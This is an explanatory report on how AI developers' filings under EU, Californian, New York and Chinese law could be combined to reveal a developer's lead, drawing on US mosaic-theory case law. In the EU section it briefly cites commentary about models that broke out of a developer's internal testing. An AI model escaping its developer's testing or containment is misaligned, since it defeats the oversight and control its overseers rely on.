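# The mosaic effect across overlapping AI disclosure laws

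## What is the mosaic effect, and what would a rival want to know?

The mosaic effect occurs when pieces of information that reveal little individually reveal something sensitive in combination. The idea comes from intelligence work and the American law of official secrecy, and it has since spread to privacy and open-data policy. It now matters for artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable AI models have to report on them to several public authorities. The European Union, California, New York and China each have their own rules, with different dates and contents. In most of the disclosures, the developer gives a range, a yes or no, or a summary instead of an exact value. But a rival company or a foreign intelligence service might combine them to work out how far ahead a developer is.

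### What combination reveals, and what follows from it

France always has at least one of its four ballistic-missile submarines on patrol, and it keeps the patrol dates secret. In early 2023 an officer at the submarines' base near Brest logged 16 runs on the fitness app Strava. The log stopped on 3 February and resumed on 25 March, NDTV reports. Two other officers' logs had the same gap. One gap could be due to an injury or a holiday, but three matching gaps at a submarine base are hard to explain except by a patrol. The newspaper Le Monde pieced this together using only public profiles. The French navy conceded "a problematic situation" but denied that it was a major risk, according to *French submarine crew accidentally leak sensitive information through Strava app* (Nilsson-Julien, 2025).

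People often conflate the fact that combined information can reveal more than its parts with the policy conclusion that somebody should therefore withhold a particular part. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls the factual claim uncontroversial and says the whole controversy is over its use as an argument, for instance when a government refuses to release a document that looks harmless. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, similarly accepts the theory as "essentially valid" but objects that American agencies have applied it in ways that nobody can falsify. An official can always suppose that an adversary holds the missing pieces, and a judge who cannot see those pieces has little evidence to check this against.

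Young (2025), in *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018*, a White House memorandum to federal agencies, defines the mosaic effect as the risk that a set of data will compromise a protected interest, such as privacy or national security, when someone combines it with other available information. The memorandum requires agencies to check for such combinations before they publish anything potentially sensitive. That is a sensible instruction for an agency, but the definition makes harm part of the term's meaning, and it is better to treat combination and harm separately. To conclude that a filing should not exist because it can be combined with others, one has to know how likely an adversary is to hold the other pieces, how much this filing adds to them, what damage the result would do, and what the public loses if the filing stays secret. For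 AI developers' filings, the public would lose a good part of the oversight that the laws set out to create.

### Three measures of a lead

A lead is how far one developer is ahead of another, and lead information is any fact that narrows an outsider's estimate of that lead. The lead can be expressed in months, training compute or measured capability.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them through repeated arithmetic over a mass of text and, later, over practice tasks. Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable of its time. The Californian and New York laws define it as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP,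 a one followed by 26 zeros. A cluster of chips performing 10^20 useful operations per second would take about eleven and a half days to reach that threshold.

Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can count it before anyone has tested the model, and because it has long been a fair guide to quality. The standard measure of quality for the first and largest stage of training is pretraining loss, which is roughly how badly the raw model predicts text. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes how this loss falls along a predictable curve as compute, model size and the amount of data grow.

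The gap is more intuitive when measured in time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked for the day when a publicly available proprietary model first matched the score of each leading open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anybody can download. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It scored 337 on the capability index Raschka used, against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2 from the American company Anthropic. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It grew because another 29 days passed, while Kimi and the older Anthropic model it had matched stayed the same.

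The gap between open and closed models also depends on the skill being measured. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports an average gap of eight points, or about four months, on a general index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a gap at least 50% longer for cybersecurity alone.

Judging by compute can lead to a different answer from either. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained this by saying that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability. He also said a developer might stay at the frontier without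 a single training run above 10^26 FLOP. A rival who ranked developers by compute could have placed Anthropic much too low.

Pretraining loss can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better) but scored lower on Anthropic's in-house capability index (137 against 149). This is because loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

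So a claim that one developer is "six months ahead" means little until someone specifies the measure, the skill and the date. Such claims can also miss unreleased models, a gap that matters more for disclosure law. Raschka's lags compare publicly available models, and he notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In Kaplan's figures for released models, Anthropic's best scored 179.4 on the in-house index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, a lead of three points, though Anthropic tested its own models in more favourable settings. Anthropic also had an unreleased November model that scored 186.3, which would widen the lead to almost ten points. But OpenAI had an unreleased November model too, and Anthropic had no score for it, so Anthropic could not have stated its lead over OpenAI.

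A competitor already knows its own position, so it needs only its rival's to compare the two. An intelligence service comparing two foreign companies has to find out both positions.

### The facts a rival would want

Most of the missing facts concern internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) applies the term when a company develops a model and makes it available for use within the company. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues count a model if it does tasks that materially shape the developer's own research or infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. The important period for estimating a developer's lead is when it is already using a model that nobody outside can use. Once a model is released, anyone can test it and compare it with others. Internal deployment provides no such evidence,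 as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, and even regulators cannot reliably determine on their own which internal systems exist.

Merely knowing that an unreleased model exists is therefore very useful to a rival, because it means that the public gap understates the real one. Dates are even more useful. If a competitor learns when a training run ended, it can compare that date with its own schedule and calculate the lead in months. A start date gives it a rough forecast of the next model. Charnock and colleagues list early knowledge of a new pretraining run among the business secrets that disclosures about internal models could reveal. Developers sometimes volunteer such information. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, so every competitor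 could infer that the run had not begun.

The size of a developer's computing cluster limits what the developer can train in a given time. A rival who also knows when a training run started and ended can estimate how much compute it used. Cluster size also suggests what the developer could attempt next, which may interest a government more than the current model does.

How much AI speeds up a developer's own research is the hardest fact to observe from outside and probably the most valuable to a rival. It determines whether a lead will grow, which can't be learned from the lead's current size in months, compute or capability. Suppose two developers are three months apart and the leader's research begins to run twice as fast as the follower's. In six months, the leader makes twelve months of progress at the follower's pace, and its lead grows to nine months. Charnock and colleagues cite a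 figure Anthropic published for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, with which staff reported becoming about four times as productive on average. They also warn that a visible shift of computing power towards internal use could push competitors to speed up their own automated research.

The planned release date comes last, mainly because it loses its value quickly. A company could use it to time a launch or a price cut. An intelligence service has less use for it, unless the model brings a new capability, for example in hacking, that the service would want to prepare for.

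Developers have recently published some of this information themselves, which complicates any complaint about the law. In September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives a snapshot of how much of the company's research is done by AI and how it allocates its compute. In November OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses, including that of an unreleased model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) admits that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but judges that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this disadvantage.

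Outsiders quickly began analyzing these figures. Within two days of Pachocki's article, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) had fitted a trend to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Anthropic's statement about compute was much less precise, covering only "most" of its models for the year. Within a day, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, had started a mosaic by guessing which models probably fell below 10^26 FLOP and which might well exceed it.

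A legal disclosure gives away only what an observer cannot already learn in these ways. That addition is its marginal information.

### Who sees what

The marginal information in a disclosure depends on who reads it. The public and competing companies see only published documents, whether required by law or voluntary. A regulator also sees the confidential filings that developers send to it, but it does not automatically see what the same developers have told regulators elsewhere. An intelligence service may be able to obtain filings from several regulators, through lawful sharing or theft, and combine them with what it has gathered by other means. If scattered filings do make up a mosaic, an intelligence service is best placed to assemble it.

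Four authorities matter most. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models. California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from developers' internal use of their own models. A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will receive similar summaries. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, registers generative AI services open to the Chinese public.

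None of these bodies set out to measure anybody's lead, but an observer might be able to estimate one precisely by combining their filings with everything that developers publish. If so, the next questions are whether that knowledge would make an AI race more dangerous and what rule-makers could do about it.

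## How have courts and classification rules tested mosaic claims?

Since the 1970s, American courts have heard the argument that harmless facts can add up to a secret. The government usually makes it when someone wants to publish or obtain information that looks innocuous. Judges have mostly accepted it, often without checking whether the pieces would fit together, because they doubted their ability to tell. The written rules for classifying information are stricter than the case law. People have also made a few attempts to work out a secret from open sources, and these are better evidence than the rulings of whether combining harmless facts can reveal one.

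### From Marchetti to Sims

The passage that later judges quote most comes from a dispute over the writings of Victor Marchetti, an intelligence officer who left the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1969 after almost fourteen years. By 1972 he had sent an article about his experiences to Esquire and six other publishers and had outlined a book. The government argued that the article contained classified information about intelligence sources, methods and operations, which Marchetti had signed an agreement not to reveal.

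In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, largely sided with the government. Marchetti had to submit his writing to the CIA before publication, and the agency had thirty days to respond. But the CIA could block only material that was classified and not already public. The court also declined to review whether the CIA had classified material properly. It wrote that "[w]hat may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to somebody who knows the context, and that courts were badly placed to learn that context. The mosaic idea thus entered the case law as a reason for judges not to review classification decisions. The court did not identify any particular facts of Marchetti's that would be more harmful in combination. Craven, one of the three judges, agreed with the result but rejected a flat rule against review. He would have let a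 challenger try to prove that a classification was arbitrary.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave much more specific reasoning in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued over the National Security Agency's (NSA) interception of their international messages, and they wanted the government to admit or deny that the NSA had acquired them. The Secretary of Defense refused, invoking the state secrets privilege, which allows the government to keep evidence out of court. The plaintiffs replied that a simple yes or no would not reveal which communication circuits the NSA was monitoring.

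The judges called this argument naive. Suppose a foreign organisation had corresponded with ten of the plaintiffs, five over one cable route and five over another. If the NSA admitted to having the first five plaintiffs' messages and denied having the others', the organisation could infer which route the agency was reading and move its traffic to the other. Each answer reveals very little until the observer matches it with private records of who used which route. *Halkin* is the closest of the major cases to the problem of AI disclosures, because a coarse disclosure is often just a yes or no, and a rival developer also has private records of its own schedule and costs.

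The court upheld the refusal. It required only a "reasonable danger" to national security and held that judges owed the government's claim the "utmost deference", although it did read the classified affidavits. It also overruled the trial judge on SHAMROCK, one of the two surveillance programmes, in which cable companies had handed telegrams to the NSA. The trial judge thought congressional committees had already revealed so much about SHAMROCK that an admission would do no further harm. Judge Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, took the same view. He pointed out that the government had already admitted, in another lawsuit, to acquiring six of one man's messages. The dispute was over how much an admission would add to what was already public, and the court decided it for the government without weighing what the committees had published.

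The Supreme Court endorsed the mosaic theory in 1985. The case arose from a request for records on MKULTRA, a CIA programme of research into brainwashing and interrogation. The request was made under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. The CIA named the research institutions that agreed to be named. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Sims v. Central Intelligence Agency*, an earlier appeal in the case, it continued to withhold the names of 21 institutions that did not agree and of all 185 individual researchers. The government argued that the researchers were intelligence sources, whom a 1947 statute told the agency's director to protect. It also argued that an institution's name could lead a foreign service to the people who had worked there.

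In *CIA v. Sims*, the Supreme Court held that the CIA director could withhold "superficially innocuous information" if it might help an observer identify a source. A university's name, for example, could nearly identify a researcher if the university had only two or three specialists in a narrow field at the time. The Court also held that the director's decisions deserved "great deference" because he knew the whole picture and judges did not. The ruling is broader than it first appears, because the mosaic argument protected information that, as the Justice Department later noted, the CIA had declassified years before.

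### Refusing to confirm that a record exists

The justices added in *Sims* that merely explaining why something must stay secret could inform a foreign intelligence agency. In a Glomar response, an agency goes further and refuses to say whether it has the requested records at all. *Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020) traces the term to the Glomar Explorer, a ship that the CIA had financed to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The press had already published the story at length when a reporter requested records connected with the ship, and the CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any.

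The logic is sound within limits. If an agency answers "we have no such records" whenever that is true, requesters can infer from a refusal to answer that records exist. To avoid this, the agency has to refuse in both cases. The same problem would arise if someone asked an AI regulator whether a particular developer had sent it a notice about an unreleased model, because the existence of the notice is itself lead information.

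A Glomar response also leaves the requester with almost nothing to dispute. In its 1976 ruling on the reporter's request, which it later quoted in *Halkin*, the D.C. Circuit tried to compensate by requiring the agency to explain its refusal publicly in as much detail as possible and let the requester test the explanation before a judge considered anything in secret. Courts have not always been so demanding since. Schulhofer's *Access to National Security Information Under the US Freedom of Information Act* cites a 2005 case in which the judge worried that the CIA's Glomar responses served less to protect intelligence than to conceal possible violations of law, but found little room to evaluate them.

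### How far deference went, and where it stopped

In 1974 Congress amended FOIA, over President Ford's veto, so that judges would decide for themselves whether the government had classified a record properly, with the burden of proof on the agency. Ford had proposed that courts uphold any classification with a "reasonable basis", and Congress refused. However, legislators also expected judges to give "substantial weight" to an agency's affidavit. Schulhofer argues that most courts now in effect apply the "reasonable basis" test that Congress rejected.

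Courts have accepted the mosaic argument as a reason to let the CIA withhold information. In *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), the D.C. Circuit allowed the agency to withhold the amounts it had paid in legal fees, since these could help expose a covert transaction when combined with other information. In 2005 a court let the agency withhold its total budget for 1947. The Seventh Circuit accepted that the CIA could withhold everything it had taken from public sources, because an official choosing what to release might miss a clue that a foreign service would catch. Schulhofer observes that the theory now covers dangers that the experts themselves do not perceive. This is hard to reconcile with the usual reason for deferring to those experts, which is that they can see dangers judges can't.

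Judges have sometimes asked for more. The D.C. Circuit's December 2019 decision in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* arose from the FBI's own interest in the theory. In 1982 the FBI's director, William Webster, published an article describing a test called Operation Mosaic. He warned that requesters could expose informants or investigations by combining FOIA releases from different dates or adding what they knew personally. Ryan Shapiro, a researcher, asked for the FBI's records on the subject. An internal "search slip" listed 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive, but the bureau then told him that no records met his request.

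The judges found the FBI's explanation insufficient. In its affidavit, the bureau did not explain why files first marked as responsive had turned out to be irrelevant. It did not specify whether some files were irrelevant or destroyed, and it gave no facts to show how it knew about the destruction. Another search had found the phrase "Operation Mosaic" in three files, which the FBI described only as counterintelligence and organised crime information. Webster had said the mosaic effect was perhaps greatest in those two fields, so the court wanted to know why the files were not about his test.

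*Shapiro* is an encouraging example for critics of deference, but a limited one, because the FBI was defending a search for records and the court never had to decide whether any set of facts formed a mosaic. A trial judge, Randolph Moss, faced that question in March 2017, in long-running litigation between the FBI and four requesters, including Shapiro. The FBI wanted to withhold search slips and the notes it makes while processing requests. Lawfare reports that Moss permitted this case by case, where release could allow a savvy requester to assemble protected information. His approach ties the claim to a particular document and risk, which is considerably more than *Marchetti* or *Sims* required.

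### The compilation rule

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out how American officials classify information. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, an undated guide to FOIA's security exemption, describes it as the current governing order. Under section 1.7(e) of the order, officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items only if it reveals an association or relationship that meets the order's standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal.

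The running logs that gave away a French submarine patrol illustrate the rule. Suppose the US Navy held three sailors' logs in its own fitness database. Each log lists dates and distances, which nobody would classify. The additional relationship is that all three logs stop and resume on the same dates. This points to the dates of a patrol, and military operations are one of the eight subjects that the order allows officials to classify. No single log reveals the patrol, so the set can be classified if an authorised official expects its disclosure to damage national security and can identify or describe the damage.

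If the navy had already announced the patrol dates, the association would add nothing secret. If the logs showed only that the three sailors liked to run on Sundays, the association would do no damage. The rule therefore excludes vague claims that information might someday be useful to somebody.

The order is also limited to information that the federal government owns, produces or controls. An equivalent rule would not have covered the French logs, because they were on a commercial app. The order would not cover an AI developer's filing with California, New York or Brussels unless the federal government came to control a copy.

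An older executive order was looser, defining classified information as information whose disclosure would cause damage "either by itself or in the context of other information". This encouraged officials to imagine whatever other pieces an adversary might hold. Perlin notes that Executive Order 13526 dropped this wording, but that courts kept relying on mosaic reasoning. Under the compilation rule, officials assess what a definite set of items reveals, whereas judges have frequently accepted claims about what one item might reveal in a set that nobody has described.

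### Two attempts at reconstruction

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to test whether a country with no access to nuclear secrets could design a bomb. The participants were physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, and Robert Selden joined after Pipkorn left. They could use only unclassified literature and some computing support. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's weapons experts told them what the result would have been.

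By 1967, after about three person-years of effort, they had designed a plutonium implosion bomb, the harder of the two basic types. The laboratory judged the design credible. This is strong evidence that competent people can work out a closely guarded government secret from open sources, though the weapons experts' answers gave the designers help they could not have found in a library.

The experiment is weaker evidence about AI developers' leads than it may seem. It is a better guide to whether rivals could rediscover a training method than to whether they could date a training run. How a bomb works follows from physics, so a capable team can work out what is missing and check a guess by calculation. No theory gives the date on which a company finished training a model, so even a skilled outsider needs some trace of the event.

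The *Progressive* case came closer to a mosaic in the strict sense. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, used published material, visits to weapons plants and interviews to write an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. In March 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political monthly, from printing it. The government contended that it could censor even information from public sources if compiling it created a grave enough danger. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He doubted that the article would enable anybody to build a bomb, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster.

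No higher court ruled on the argument. In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the Madison Press Connection, printed a letter that contained much of the same material as the article. It was written by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons. The government dropped the case, and The Progressive published the article in its November issue. Morland published corrections a month later.

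A determined amateur had recovered the main idea but got some details wrong, which is probably typical of reconstruction from scattered sources. He could not be sure how much he had right, but the lawsuit suggested that his article had some substance, since the government had little reason to sue over nonsense. An official who objects to a mosaic risks confirming it, and a developer that asks a regulator to suppress a particular figure runs the same risk if the request becomes known.

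### Trying to restrict open data

The Reagan administration tried to apply mosaic reasoning to unclassified information in general. National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Reagan signed in September 1984, dealt with the security of telecommunications and computer systems. It rested partly on the view that unclassified information can reveal classified or otherwise sensitive matters when aggregated. The directive gave the NSA a leading role in protecting such information, including on civilian agencies' computers.

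In October 1986, John Poindexter, the national security adviser, used the directive to issue a policy on "sensitive but unclassified" information. It covered any information whose disclosure could harm national security or other federal interests, and its examples included economic, financial, agricultural and technological information. Officials also visited commercial database companies, including Mead Data Central, which ran the Lexis and Nexis services, to ask how foreign customers used the companies' data.

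Members of Congress, librarians and the information industry objected that the category had no clear boundary and that the policy put a military intelligence agency in charge of civilian information. Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the policy in March 1987. The Computer Security Act of 1987 then made a civilian body, the National Bureau of Standards, responsible for standards for sensitive unclassified federal systems. The act gave agencies no new authority to withhold records under FOIA. Another directive replaced NSDD-145 in 1990.

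The policy's main weakness was that officials did not have to name a secret. Almost any large database contains facts that could reveal something sensitive when combined with others, so officials could not use that possibility alone to decide which databases to leave alone. A proposal to make AI filings confidential simply because they might form a mosaic would have the same problem.

### Criticism, and an attempt to measure deference

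Pozen found that federal agencies asserted the mosaic theory more aggressively after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In that period, the Third Circuit appeals court upheld the government's closure of immigration hearings for people it had detained after the attacks. According to Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory*, the judges reasoned that information presented at the hearings could help terrorists evade detection, and that missing information could also help them by showing what investigators had not yet discovered. By that reasoning no hearing could count as safe, which illustrates Pozen's complaint that nobody can falsify such claims.

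Pozen also argues that mosaic claims conflict with FOIA's text and purpose and are open to abuse. An agency that wants to hide an embarrassing record can always suggest that an unnamed adversary might combine it with other information. He wants judges to depart from precedent and scrutinise these claims more closely. The case for closer scrutiny does not depend on bad faith, because honest officials also have reason to overestimate the risk of disclosure when they will be blamed for a leak and get no credit for openness.

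Jaffer criticizes how the government has used the mosaic theory to withhold its own information, to silence people who would otherwise have a right to speak, and to collect information that citizens would otherwise keep to themselves. The result, in his words as quoted by Just Security, is "a concentration of information in government hands". The same reasoning can also work against the government, and anyone who accepts it as an argument for secrecy should find it hard to dismiss there. In a case about the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records, a federal judge found that individually trivial records could form a detailed picture of a person's life, which supported treating the collection as a search under the Constitution.

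Perlin tried to measure how deferential courts are in practice. She collected 106 rulings on FOIA's exemption for classified records, all issued after Executive Order 13526, and graded the government's supporting declarations from 0 to 3. A declaration scored 0 if it offered little more than stock phrases, and 3 if it described a concrete harm and explained how disclosure would cause it. She graded the declarations without looking at the outcomes, gave the government the benefit of the doubt, and had ten students check a sample.

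The quality of the declaration had no statistically significant effect on how courts ruled. Courts upheld the government in 16 of the 21 cases with clearly inadequate declarations (76%), 33 of the 44 with middling ones (75%), and 35 of the 41 with clearly adequate ones (85%). They rejected the government's position in only five cases across the whole sample.

Perlin concludes that most courts rubber-stamp these claims. The 76% figure supports her fairly well, because judges can ask for a better declaration when they find one inadequate, and they seldom did. The study's failure to find an effect of declaration quality is weaker evidence because there were so few cases. A rough 95% interval for the gap between the worst and the best declarations runs from 12 points in favour of the worst to 30 points in favour of the best, so the study could easily have missed a substantial effect. The study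 also covers all claims about classified records, only some of which are mosaic claims.

The government replies that judges cannot know what an adversary already holds. Officials who follow foreign intelligence services have some idea which pieces those services possess, and explaining this in open court would help those services. This is a good reason to keep parts of the explanation from the public, but not from the judge, who can hear it behind closed doors, as happened in *Halkin*. Schulhofer adds that courts regularly bring in expertise they lack, and that judges routinely weigh secrecy against openness.

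Much of what an adversary holds is public. Perlin describes a lawsuit in which the Washington Post sought 2,000 documents on the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages from Tehran. Seven years into the litigation, a court-appointed expert reviewed a sample of the withheld records and raised doubts. The Defense Department then reviewed the records again and released a number of them, including the text of an Associated Press news report that foreign governments could already read.

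### Five questions for a mosaic claim

These disputes suggest what anyone should have to explain before withholding a fact as part of a mosaic. For example, a developer might want to hide the month its staff began using an unreleased model, perhaps under one of the redaction clauses in the AI laws.

1. Which items combine? The developer should be able to list them, for example the month itself, the known size of its computing cluster and the release date of its previous model. The judges in *Halkin* could describe the pieces and how they fitted together. In *Halperin* the other pieces were hypothetical.

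2. Which observer would combine them? A competitor with its own training schedule can do more with a date than a journalist can. An intelligence service may also have confidential filings that neither of them has seen.

3. What fact does the combination add? This is the "additional association" of the compilation rule. Here it might be that the developer had a much better model four months before anybody outside knew.

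4. What harm would that fact do, and how likely is it? Lost sales are a different matter from a more dangerous race, and may justify less secrecy.

5. What did the observer know already? If the developer's chief executive has mentioned the month in an interview, hiding it in a filing protects nothing. The courts have neglected this question more than any other, although for AI developers it is often the easiest to investigate, because they publish so much about themselves.

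## What must developers disclose to the EU, California and New York, and when?

Developers of the most capable models must notify the European Union while a model is still in training, and submit a long confidential report by the time they release it. California and New York require less information about each model, but they also require regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. Competitors and the public mainly see safety frameworks and the documents that accompany a release. None of the three laws requires a developer to state how far ahead of its competitors it is, although one European provision comes close.

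### Europe's notice during training

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk. Under the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing this threshold or of learning that it will. The Digital Omnibus, a recent package of amendments to the Act, did not change Article 52.

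The duty to give notice starts when the developer learns that it will pass the threshold. In its answers to frequently asked questions, the European Commission points out that a developer has to set aside compute for a large run in advance, so it can know the total before training ends. The Commission expects developers to estimate that total before a large pretraining run begins, so a developer that follows this guidance could have to give notice before training starts.

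A frontier developer would gain very little time by waiting until a training run reaches the threshold. A cluster performing 10^20 useful operations per second would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours, so the notice would be due roughly 15 days after the run began. If such a developer notifies on time, anyone who learns the date of the notice can infer that the run began at most about 15 days earlier or had not yet begun.

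The notice may reveal much less about the size of the run, because the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of the American one. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to them. They also warned, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that hundreds of models could pass the EU threshold within a few years.

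A developer has to include enough information to show that its model meets the threshold, and it could probably do this with a lower bound. However, the Commission suggests two ways of calculating compute, one from the model's architecture and one from the hardware. The hardware calculation normally multiplies the number of chips by their effective speed and running time, so a developer that files it may also reveal the size of its cluster and the planned length of the run.

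The Commission treats all versions that a developer builds from the same large pretraining run as one model, so notices correspond to pretraining runs rather than product names. If a company launches a product under a new name without having sent a new notice, the AI Office can infer that the company has improved an older base model. If a notice arrives and no product follows for months, the Office has reason to think that a new base model is in training or already in use. Outsiders often have to guess whether a product uses a new base model because, as the Commission notes, the answer can depend on unpublished details of training.

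It is less clear whether a developer must report a model it never intends to sell. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (虎嗅网, 2026) argues that this exclusion leaves a gap for models such as those that broke out of OpenAI's internal testing in the summer of 2026.

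The Commission considers that internal use can count as placing a model on the market, at least if the model is essential to a product or service for customers in the EU or affects the rights of people there. A model that only speeds up its developer's own research might meet neither condition, so the developer could argue that it doesn't have to report it.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. In September it would not say which model versions are available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If a list appears, its value to a rival will depend on when the Commission adds each model. An entry soon after the notice could reveal a model months before its release, whereas an entry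 at release would add only a legal classification that most observers could have guessed. Because the Commission must protect trade secrets, it has a good reason to wait for the release.

### What the AI Office learns at release

Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The summary covers data, so it reveals little about the model's capabilities. Many developers have so far published only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

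Technical documentation is more informative but not public. The developer keeps it ready in case the AI Office requests it, and national authorities can ask the Office to request it on their behalf. The documentation includes the model's energy consumption, which a developer may estimate from compute if it has not measured it. An expert who knows the training energy and the type of chip could reverse the calculation to estimate the compute.

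The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides most of the detail on what developers of systemic-risk models must disclose. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. A signatory gives the AI Office a model report by the time it places the model on the European market. The signatory can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report in the meantime and the Office considers that it is acting in good faith. It may redact the report only where national security law requires this.

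The report contains all the test results that help to explain the model's risks. A competitor can usually run its own tests on the model by then, so these results reveal less than one might expect. The parts that cover more than the released model are more sensitive. The developer describes how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop other models. It outlines the techniques and assets it intends to use over the next six months, and how its more advanced models may differ in capability from its current ones. It also has to report material changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a new architecture that uses compute much more efficiently. If Kaplan is right about the importance of algorithms, a description of a better one could help a competitor more than a compute figure.

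These are high-level descriptions, and the code acknowledges that plans may change. But the developer must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months on each of its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, or if the developer will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month. In the second case, it gives the Office the approximate release date.

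Another exemption has a similar side effect. The code's security rules do not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model with freely downloadable weights, so a developer that claims the exemption in effect admits that its model trails the best open-weight one.

### Forecasts of the next risk tier

A signatory also has to write a safety framework explaining how it will assess and limit systemic risks. The framework normally defines tiers for each risk, which are measurable levels of capability. At least one tier has to be beyond what the model has reached. For each risk with tiers, Measure 1.1 of the code requires the developer to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached.

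The evaluator METR (2025) included such estimates in a template framework it published in August 2025. The template covers four main risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A developer that followed it would therefore have at least four forecasts on file.

Suppose a developer's best model has reached the second cyber tier, and in January the developer gives a 50% chance of having a third-tier model by June and a 90% chance by December. This capability forecast comes from the people best placed to make one, and it covers when the developer will have the model, not when it will sell it. If the developer hasn't released a third-tier model by the end of the year, the AI Office can reasonably suspect that it is holding one back.

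In practice the forecast could be much vaguer. The developer may give a range of dates if it explains its assumptions and uncertainties. Developers also define their own tiers, so one company's third tier could correspond to another's second, and an observer would have to translate between the definitions before comparing forecasts. Published frameworks help with this, because California law requires large developers to describe their capability thresholds in them.

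The code does not require the AI Office to combine the forecasts into a figure for the whole industry. Any aggregation is voluntary and happens before filing, when a developer may base its estimate partly on surveys or forecasts it produced with other developers. If five companies submitted the same joint estimate, their filings would show when the industry expects to reach a capability but not which company will get there first.

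However, companies have to share their expectations to produce a joint estimate, and participants can use the estimate to infer what the others expect. In a group of two, a company that predicted 14 months and sees an average of 10 can work out that the other predicted 6. In a larger group, each company learns less about any other.

Developers must send the AI Office their full framework, and every update to it, within five business days of approving it. Each update includes a date and a list of changes, so the Office can see whether a forecast date has moved earlier. A signatory has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can also remove sensitive commercial information from the summary. The date of a company's next jump in capability is the kind of information it could remove, so the forecasts are confidential unless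 a developer chooses to publish them.

### Incidents and the first information requests

An incident report can reveal a model that its developer has not announced. Under the code, the developer identifies the model involved, gives the incident's start and end dates and explains what led to it. After becoming aware that its model was involved, the developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

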